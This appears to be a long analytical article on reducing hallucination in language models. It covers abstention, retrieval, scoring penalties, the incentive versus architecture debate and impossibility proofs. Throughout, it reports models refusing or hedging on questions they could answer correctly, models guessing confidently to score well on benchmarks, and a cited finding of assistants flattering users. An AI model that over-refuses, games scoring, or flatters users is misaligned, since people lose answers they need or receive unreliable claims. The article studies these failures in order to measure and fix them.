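| A finished model is ready to answer when unsure | Add an instruction to abstain | Deployer or user | Anything from no effect to refusing nearly everything |
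| Accuracy scores favour models that guess | Penalize errors and state the penalty in the question | Benchmark maker | One penalty doesn't suit every use |
| The model has learned a common falsehood | Correct the training text or edit the model | Developer | Little effect on falsehoods that nobody has noticed |
| The model fails to recall a fact it has learned | Have it reason before it answers | Developer, deployer or user | Slower and more expensive answers |
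| The model miscalculates | Run a program to do the calculation | Developer or deployer | False confidence in results from wrong inputs |
| The user asks for references the model doesn't have | Look up each reference | Deployer or user | Rejection of real works missing from the database |
| The search returns a misleading page | Compare the page with another source | Deployer or user | Refusals when the other source is the one at fault |

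Other researchers have drawn up similar lists. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) arranges fixes by the stage of a model's life and includes model editing, which corrects a specific wrong association without retraining the whole model. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) does the same for systems that retrieve documents. In one example, a user asks how much a company raised in December 2018, and the system finds text about 2018 that doesn't mention fundraising. The suggested fixes include fine-tuning the model to decline to answer and using software that detects ambiguous questions.

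Such lists are a good source of possible fixes, but a developer also needs to know how many errors each fix prevents and what happens when two fixes target the same errors.

### A worked example with two fixes

Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 questions and correctly answers the 600 whose answers it has learned. On the other 400, it guesses wrongly 360 times and abstains 40 times. A search tool would supply half of the missing facts. Abstention training would stop two-thirds of the wrong guesses but also make the model withhold a tenth of its right answers. The last three columns give the score when a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses 0, 1 or 3 points.

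| Fixes | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 | 360 | 40 | 600 | 240 | −480 |
| Retrieval | 800 | 180 | 20 | 800 | 620 | 260 |
| Abstention training | 540 | 120 | 340 | 540 | 420 | 180 |
| Both | 720 | 60 | 220 | 720 | 660 | 540 |

Retrieval alone prevents 180 errors and abstention training alone prevents 240, but together they prevent only 300. Both fixes prevent the same 120 errors, so adding the separate figures counts those errors twice. The value of a fix therefore depends on which fixes are already in place. Retrieval prevents 180 errors in the original chatbot but only 60 in one that has already had abstention training.

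Abstention training prevents more errors than retrieval but scores lower at all three penalties, because it loses 60 right answers while retrieval adds 200. If the company had to choose one, training would be better only if an error did more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good.

With no penalty for errors, retrieval alone has the highest score, so a company that tracked only accuracy would not add training. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, retrieval and training together score highest. Adding training to retrieval prevents 120 errors but loses 80 right answers, so it raises the score whenever the penalty for an error is more than two-thirds of a point.

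For simplicity, the example assumes that the model never gets a known fact wrong, that retrieval never introduces an error, and that abstention training has the same proportional effect with and without retrieval. It also assumes that all errors do equal harm, abstentions do none, and neither fix costs money. Finally, it assumes that the model uses every fact it retrieves, which real models often don't. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a small Mistral model the correct evidence for questions it had confidently got wrong, and it still got 32% of them wrong.

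The share of right answers lost, a tenth in this case, can also change, because a developer can adjust the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### What happened when researchers combined fixes

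Wei and colleagues' experiments include a real version of this example. They tested two models with and without the three-way reward, and with and without retrieved documents. The figures are averages over four question sets.

| Fixes | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Retrieval | 37.7% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
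| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

Retrieval alone did not reduce Llama's errors. With documents, the model abstained on 8% of questions instead of 15%, and the extra answers included both right and wrong ones. With the three-way reward, retrieval hardly changed the number of errors, and Qwen's rose slightly. But it doubled Qwen's right answers and raised Llama's by 13 percentage points, so someone who counted only errors might wrongly decide that these models didn't need retrieval.

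With a penalty of 1 for each error, the combination scored best by a wide margin for both models. With no penalty, retrieval alone scored one point higher than the combination for Qwen, as in the invented example, but the combination still scored higher for Llama. These comparisons isolate the effect of retrieval only if the same trained copy answered with and without documents.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient with an automatic gate. The gate scores how well the model's repeated answers agree, how little the answer changes when the question is reworded, and how many of its words come from the supplied text. It blocks the answer if the average of the three scores is below 0.45.

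On 50 test items, GPT-4o-mini hallucinated 38% of the time with neither fix, 20% with the gate and 0% with the instruction. GPT-3.5-turbo hallucinated 50% of the time with neither, 24% with the gate, 6% with the instruction and 4% with both. Hintsanen recommends using both, but adding the gate to the instruction reduced GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucinations by only one item. The instruction also made GPT-4o-mini refuse one of the ten answerable questions, which adding the gate couldn't undo.

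The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o-mini would choose one source and repeat its answer consistently, so the gate let through seven of ten such answers. A second test used 100 questions without any supporting text, and abstaining was the correct response to all of them. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the instruction to abstain on only 62. The gate blocked all 100, but a gate that blocked every answer regardless of the question would also have had a perfect score.

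Two fixes can also strengthen each other. A common preference-training method keeps widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, even when the model knows nothing about the subject. Huang and colleagues capped that gap, with a lower cap where the model was less certain. They then had the model abstain when it seemed unsure, while requiring it to keep at least 97% of its right answers. The number of errors avoided by abstaining exceeded the number of right answers lost by 54 with the cap, but by only 8 with ordinary preference training.

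A developer who tested abstention only on the ordinary model would probably have rejected it. The ceiling did much less by itself, reducing confident errors by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data. The reduction of up to 35% that the paper highlights came from a stress test that repeated the same data eight times.

### Fewer errors or fewer answers?

A model can make fewer errors because it has improved or because it answers less often. A developer can tell which by running the old and new versions at several levels of caution and plotting right answers against errors. If the new version gives more right answers for the same number of errors, it has improved. If its points fall on the old version's curve, the fix has only made it more cautious, which the developer could have done by changing a threshold. Yona and colleagues likewise recommend measuring how much useful information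 each fix removes.

A result from Huang and colleagues shows how misleading an error count can be. They asked a version of Llama 3.1 to reconsider its answers to 830 questions. It had answered all of them confidently, half correctly and half incorrectly. The model withdrew almost every answer, which eliminated 99.5% of the errors but also 98.1% of the right answers.

Researchers tried cautious prompts, reconsideration, repeated sampling, a change to decoding and a confidence threshold on four small models. None removed more than 8.3% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. The models had given these wrong answers a probability of at least 95%, so the errors were among the hardest to catch.

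Even an 8% reduction may overstate what a fix achieved. When the researchers ran the same questions again with no fix, up to 3.7% of the errors disappeared. They had picked questions the models got wrong, and some answers change whenever the test conditions change slightly. Medical researchers see the same effect, called regression to the mean, when they recruit patients at their sickest, because many would have improved without treatment. They account for it by including an untreated group, and a developer can do the same by rerunning the old model alongside the new one.

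Zong and colleagues checked whether their prompt made GPT-5 mini abstain on the right questions. Whenever the model abstained, they made it give its best guess, which let them see whether the withheld answer would have been wrong. They then calculated a targeting score:

targeting = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

A model that abstains at random scores 0 on average, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones scores 1. Removing each part of the prompt in turn gave these results:

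| Prompt | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without a request for confidence | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Without principles about honesty and evidence | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

The version without a request for confidence had the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but the worst targeting. It abstained on three-quarters of the questions, including many it would have answered correctly. All three parts improved targeting.

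The researchers also compared the complete prompt with a simpler method that withheld the answers with the lowest stated confidence. They made both methods answer the same number of questions. Without this matching, a developer could easily credit a prompt with an improvement that came from answering fewer questions. The simpler method did better with GPT-5 mini (32% of answers wrong, compared with 36%), but the complete prompt did better with Llama 3 8B (52% wrong, compared with 57%).

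As a model becomes more cautious, it also tends to lose more right answers for each further error it avoids. In the self-assessment method that Şenol tested, the loosest threshold lost about 1.5 right answers for each error avoided. Tightening the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost nearly three for each further error avoided. A developer who looked only at the average over all thresholds would miss how much worse the trade-off was at that last step. The method also takes three calls to the model per question instead of one, which matters to a company that pays for each call.

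### Testing for new refusals

Before applying a fix, a developer should save a set of questions that the model answers correctly, then count how many it refuses afterwards. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model correctly answered 83.7% of questions about well-known subjects without any documents, but scored about six points lower when given retrieved documents and told to answer only from them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it said "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them.

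When the researchers supplied only irrelevant passages, the model abstained in all 147 attempts, even though it could have answered most of the questions correctly. The instruction had stopped it from using anything it had learned in training. A law firm may want this from a tool that summarizes contracts, but it would frustrate users of a general chatbot.

Cautious instructions can also make models abstain when they would have answered correctly. *CLADE* (2026) tested an instruction not to answer when a retrieved page gave only a broad category instead of the specific answer. Abstentions on such pages rose by 15.2 percentage points, as intended. But they also rose by 9.1 points on pages that did name the answer, which reduced right answers there by 6.3 points.

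Conversely, a fix that works on one kind of error can fail on another that looks similar. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) told three small models to abstain if the retrieved passages didn't contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models almost always abstained. When Setiawan replaced a name or date in one passage so that it gave a wrong answer, they still answered 41.6% of the time. That passage contained enough information to answer, but the information was false.

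Setiawan then added a second step, in which the model also answered without documents and the system abstained if the two answers conflicted. Answers based on misleading passages fell to 13.3%, but the system also abstained on 49.8% of the questions that the models had answered correctly from good passages.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading passages are. Suppose they affect 50 of 1,000 questions and the model would answer the other 950 correctly. The extra step would stop about 14 answers based on misleading passages and lose about 473 correct answers. The step would make sense only where most of the documents were suspect or errors were extremely harmful.

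### Testing on other subjects

Abstention that works on one benchmark may not carry over to others. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes an earlier abstention method that was usually right when it answered, but gave far fewer right answers on questions unlike its training data. The Llama copy that had learned from examples to abstain refused most school mathematics problems. A developer should therefore also test the fix on subjects and question formats that played no part in its design. The test should be run both with and without the benchmark's usual warning about errors, in case the model abstains only when it sees the warning.

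A good test also needs a mix of questions the model can answer, questions it can't, and questions that have no answer, with separate results for each group.

*KARL* (2026) warns that a fixed three-way reward can push a model into abstaining on nearly everything early in training. If every response in a group is "I don't know", all of them earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. Wei and colleagues used this kind of reward without such a collapse, so it doesn't always happen. A developer can catch it early by tracking right answers, errors and abstentions throughout training.

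Blanket hedging is harder to notice, because the model still answers every question. If it adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, it makes no confident errors under a strict definition, but users can't tell which answers to check. A developer can detect this by comparing the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers. If the rates are about the same, the hedges are useless. It is also a warning sign if the model no longer gives any unhedged answers.

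### Measuring again after release

Users ask different questions from those in benchmarks, so a deployer has to measure again once the product is in use. *AgenticFinBench* is a useful example because NashNova Research drew most of the questions from 14,697 requests that users had made over 30 days. Checking each claim lowered the leading system's quality score by 7.6 points and moved it to fourth place, so a general quality score had missed serious factual errors. A random sample of requests would be better for regular monitoring, because NashNova filtered out duplicates and requests that depended on an earlier conversation, and those may have a different error rate.

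Small samples won't reveal small improvements. A deployer would have to check about 6,700 answers from before the change and another 6,700 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 5% to 4%.

Even a large fall in errors may have another cause, such as easier questions or a search engine that improved in the same month. Giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of users for a few weeks would largely rule out these explanations, because both halves would ask similar questions during the same period. The deployer should compare abstentions and right answers as well as errors. It could also check whether users with the new version rephrase their questions more often after a refusal, which would suggest that the model is withholding answers people need.

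A fix can also stop working when the developer updates the model. Zong and colleagues gave three models much the same permission to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. A deployer that keeps its old prompt after switching models could end up with a chatbot that refuses almost everything or goes back to guessing, so deployers should repeat the tests after every update.

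## Whether single-cause explanations lead to the wrong fixes

Developers have to choose which fixes to test before they have any results, so they usually rely on some idea of what causes hallucination. Two rival explanations have attracted particular attention since September 2025. Developers who blame the incentives that grading creates will want new scoring rules, while those who blame the design of the models will expect such rules to achieve little and will build outside checks instead.

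### The incentive explanation

The abstract of OpenAI's 2025 preprint states that an "epidemic" of penalizing uncertain responses "can only be addressed through a socio-technical mitigation", which means changing how existing benchmarks score answers and getting influential leaderboards to adopt the changes. The word "only" applies to the penalizing of uncertainty, and few people would dispute that benchmarks will keep penalizing it until someone changes them. A hurried reader could mistake this for a claim that hallucination has only one remedy.

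The same preprint lists several causes of hallucination, including missing facts, poor models and errors in the training text. It also lists problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message, and prompts unlike those in training. For example, few people ask whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, so some models may get it wrong. The preprint adds that several factors can combine to produce one error.

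Grading comes later in the argument, as the reason post-training fails to remove errors that began in pretraining. OpenAI's summary for general readers says hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation methods. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues call reliability "not only a modelling problem" but also a problem of designing evaluations.

They also use stronger language. The preprint calls the abundance of badly aligned evaluations "the root problem", the summary offers "a straightforward fix", and the *Nature* abstract presents hallucination "as an incentive problem". They concentrate on grading because many good fixes already exist, but developers are reluctant to adopt any that lower benchmark scores. The preprint contrasts hallucination with some models' habit of opening every response with "Certainly". One test is enough to discourage that habit, because dropping the word doesn't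 lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers scores on most of them. On this account, other fixes are still needed, and better grading would help developers adopt them.

### How the press reported it

Several articles reduced this argument to a single cause. McKay's *AI Hallucinations Are a Test-Taking Problem, Says OpenAI* described two root causes but put only one in the headline, and said the solution lay "not in better technology" but in changing how the field evaluates success. The United Nations University's post *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* called the persistence of hallucinations "a measurement problem" and not primarily a technical one. On the discussion site Slashdot, sciencehabit repeated the *Science* headline *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

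Other readers drew the opposite lesson from the same preprint, that hallucinations are inevitable, although it has a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". *Hallucinations Are Inherent to AI* (McKissock, 2025), a post for a university library, cited the preprint as evidence that hallucinations are "an inherent mathematical inevitability". It also cited a *Computerworld* article whose headline described OpenAI as admitting this. The business school IMD wrote of "a Gödelian inevitability", though it made an exception for a system that says "I don't know".

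Some readers came to believe that changing the tests could fix hallucination, because they had heard only the part of the argument about grading. Others had heard only the proof about pretraining and thought nobody could fix it at all.

These few articles aren't a representative sample, and some coverage was fuller. InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* explained both stages and quoted critics. One critic, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that OpenAI's example of a more careful model would answer "I don't know" more than half the time, and said nobody would use it. The figure comes from SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. Still, frequent refusals are a drawback that the headlines didn't mention.

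### The architecture explanation

In *Incentives or Ontology*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer learns which words tend to occur together, not facts. Where the training text is plentiful, the continuation that fits best is usually true. Where the text is sparse, the model still has to fill the gap with words that fit. On their account, the model can't detect the gap, because a rare fact and a missing one both look like a weak pattern. Rewards might therefore make it guess less often, but only an outside check could eliminate hallucination.

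Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that pretraining contains no test of truth and that "I don't know" is a learned pattern of words, but a model can learn to produce those words in the right circumstances. Some Gemma and Claude models have internal signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and altering those signals changed whether the models answered. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that not knowing has "no internal correlate" in a transformer. The claim is more plausible for errors about familiar subjects, where such signals are much weaker.

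The evidence comes from a system called the Licensing Oracle. A language model proposes an answer, and a separate program checks it against a structured database. If the database doesn't support the answer, the system abstains. In tests on questions about US rivers and about philosophers, every answer that passed the check was correct, and performance differed by less than 2% between the two subjects. Without the check, the model kept giving false answers, even when prompts or fine-tuning had introduced the option to abstain.

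The experiment shows that a reliable check can stop false answers on subjects that the database covers, but not why the model gave them. The same check would stop false answers from a person guessing at random. Ackermann and Emanuilov also don't report how many correct answers the check blocked.

Prompts and fine-tuning also don't really test the incentive explanation, which concerns what a model is rewarded for. When Wei and colleagues changed the reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 70.6% of questions to 12.9%. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that incentives can reduce guessing, though they could fairly reply that 12.9% isn't zero. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a fix has to eliminate hallucination or only make it much rarer. Most companies would be very pleased with a fall that large if they could keep the right answers.

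### What the impossibility proofs prove

A more general argument that hallucination is inevitable comes from the theory of computation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a computable "ground truth" on every input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar proof, using a method that Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets.

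First, list all the models in some class, and all possible questions. Then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | No | No | Yes |
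| Model 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth, as defined | No | Yes | No |

Each model gets at least one question wrong, and the method works even for an endless list of models. But the correct answers are set to make each model fail, so the proof doesn't show how often models will be wrong about birthdays or court cases. Some program does answer every question correctly, because the truth in the proof is computable, but that program can't be on the list. The proof also defines a hallucination as any response other than the right answer, so model 1 would still have failed if it had replied "I don't know" to question 1.

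Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model must fail on infinitely many questions, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It matches question k with model k mod (k + 1), the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model again gets only one question designed to defeat it. Matching each model with infinitely many questions would repair the proof.

Another of their theorems concerns the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Any model that must answer yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the correct answers for those in a table and have a perfect method, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Here again, a system could avoid errors by abstaining. It could run each program for an hour and answer "yes" if it stops and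 "I don't know" otherwise, though it would often be unhelpful.

These proofs give little support to the case against transformers in particular. Mohsin and colleagues point out that their results apply to any architecture, so a company that replaced the transformer would face the same limits. They name these theoretical limits as only one of four interconnected sources of hallucination, along with flawed or incomplete data, grading that rewards fabrication, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

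Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied a different limit, the trade-off between breadth and validity. A "language" here is a set of valid texts, such as all the true statements about a subject. OpenAI's preprint summarizes this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A cautious model can keep to well-supported statements, but it will then never make some true ones.

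OpenAI counters claims that hallucination is inevitable with the example of a simple system. It has a database of answers to fixed questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8. It answers "I don't know" to everything else. As long as the database is correct, the system never hallucinates.

This is a valid counterexample if abstentions don't count as hallucinations, and it doesn't contradict the proofs. The system has almost no breadth, and its failures to answer most questions would count as hallucinations under Xu and colleagues' definition. It also avoids the error bound for base models because its output looks nothing like ordinary training text. But few people would use it as a chatbot, and it doesn't show how rare errors could become in a system that answers questions on most subjects.

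The system also closely resembles the Licensing Oracle, since both answer only what a trusted store of facts or rules supports. OpenAI uses its example to show that hallucination is avoidable, while Ackermann and Emanuilov use theirs to show that a transformer can't avoid it on its own. Both conclusions can be true because they differ on whether "the model" includes the database, and a hospital that buys the whole system has little reason to care about that distinction.

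### Testing both explanations against differences between models

Neither explanation predicts how much a particular model will guess. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models the same SimpleQA questions in February 2026, with no instructions about scoring. Their published scores imply these guess rates, which could be off by a few points because the scores are rounded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guess rate |
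|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | about 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | about 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | about 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | about 48% |

The companies don't publish their full designs, but all four models are almost certainly transformers, and all four companies compete on much the same benchmarks. These shared conditions can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro guessed about twice as readily as Claude Opus 4.5. Architecture also can't explain why GPT-5-mini's guess rate rose from about 25% to about 98% when the prompt told it to guess if unsure, because the network was the same both times.

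A condition that hallucinating models share could still be necessary for hallucination, but testing that requires models without it. The bigram models that Miao and Kearns trained on film records had no attention mechanism, and nobody had selected them for their scores on public benchmarks, yet they also produced false records. So neither the transformer nor binary grading is necessary for a model to produce plausible falsehoods. Learning to imitate text from limited examples is a better candidate for a necessary condition, because both the bigram models and chatbots do it.

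This test doesn't rule out a narrower version of the incentive explanation. Binary grading might be necessary for high guess rates to persist after post-training, even if errors can arise without it. However, pressure from customers and raters could also keep guess rates high.

### The case for naming one cause

Public health has often done well by concentrating on one cause. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump on Broad Street, and local officials removed the pump's handle. Other conditions contributed to the outbreak, including a leaking cesspool near the well and a bacterium that Snow couldn't identify, but the pump was the one that officials could disable within a day.

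The outbreak was already fading, as Snow acknowledged, so removing the handle may have saved few lives. His better evidence came from south London, where two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One used dirtier water from the Thames, while the other had moved its intake upstream. Over seven weeks, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Little else differed between the two groups of houses, so Snow had good grounds for singling out the water.

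Smoking is a similar case. Asbestos, radon and inherited susceptibility also contribute to lung cancer, but campaigns, taxes and bans aimed at smoking helped to reduce the share of American adults who smoke from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, and death rates from lung cancer eventually fell too. Meanwhile, tobacco companies funded research into other causes and stressed, correctly, that the disease was complicated, which helped to delay action. An AI company could use a list of twenty causes of hallucination to delay action too.

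The incentive explanation also points to something people can change. Nobody can make every obscure fact appear often in the training text, but the people who run a benchmark can rewrite its scoring rule fairly quickly. A simple message may help companies act together, too. Each has a reason to wait for the others, because a company that makes its models more cautious while its rivals don't may fall in the rankings. The architecture explanation is harder to act on, because its main remedy depends on someone having compiled a reliable database.

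But Snow had compared houses with and without the dirty water. Researchers have made that kind of comparison for training rewards and found that the rewards strongly affect guessing. They haven't yet made it for public benchmarks, and changing those benchmarks is the incentive explanation's proposed fix.

### The case against, and the evidence of misdirected effort

Naming one cause can hide the others that act with it. When workers with lung cancer sued asbestos companies, the companies often blamed the workers' smoking, although many of the cancers would not have occurred without asbestos. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a developer who focused only on incentives might have stopped after changing the reward and missed the extra correct answers that retrieval brought. A developer who relied only on outside sources of knowledge might have given Llama documents without changing the reward,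 but adding documents alone did not reduce its errors.

Focusing only on benchmarks could also overlook the people who rate a model's responses. Müller and colleagues treat their influence as a separate explanation, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. They cite a 2024 study that found systematic flattery in five AI assistants. New scoring rules for factual questions wouldn't change what raters prefer. A developer would also need to change the raters' instructions, or check facts before rewarding a response.

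OpenAI's preprint comes closest to advising against another fix when it recommends changing existing benchmarks "rather than introducing additional hallucination evaluations". Two months later, Artificial Analysis introduced such an evaluation, AA-Omniscience. The guess rate of Google's models on it later fell sharply, though perhaps for other reasons. But Artificial Analysis also built the test into its main index, which is close to what OpenAI wanted, so the advice was not clearly bad.

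There is little evidence that either explanation has misdirected money or research. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on each kind of fix, so outsiders would struggle to detect a shift. The visible signs, if anything, suggest there hasn't been one. Researchers kept publishing work on retrieval, fine-tuning, decoding and internal signals throughout 2026, and Kalai and colleagues themselves describe retrieval and consistency checks as effective. The guess rate of OpenAI's models rose again with GPT-5.5, which suggests the company had not put all its effort into discouraging guesses.

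The clearest example of overconfidence in one remedy concerns retrieval, which supplies missing knowledge. Lawyers who believed LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations may have checked fewer answers than they should have. But the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents, so the money spent on retrieval was not necessarily wasted.

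Yona and colleagues argue that models have improved mostly by learning more facts. If they are right, developers may have put too little effort into helping models recognize what they don't know. However, the extra facts also prevented errors, and developers may have tried to improve self-knowledge and found it harder than adding facts.

To show that an explanation led a company to the wrong fix, an investigator would need to know which fixes the company considered, why it rejected some, and how well the rejected ones would have worked for the same money. A company could find out by taking a few rejected proposals from its records and testing them against the fix it chose.
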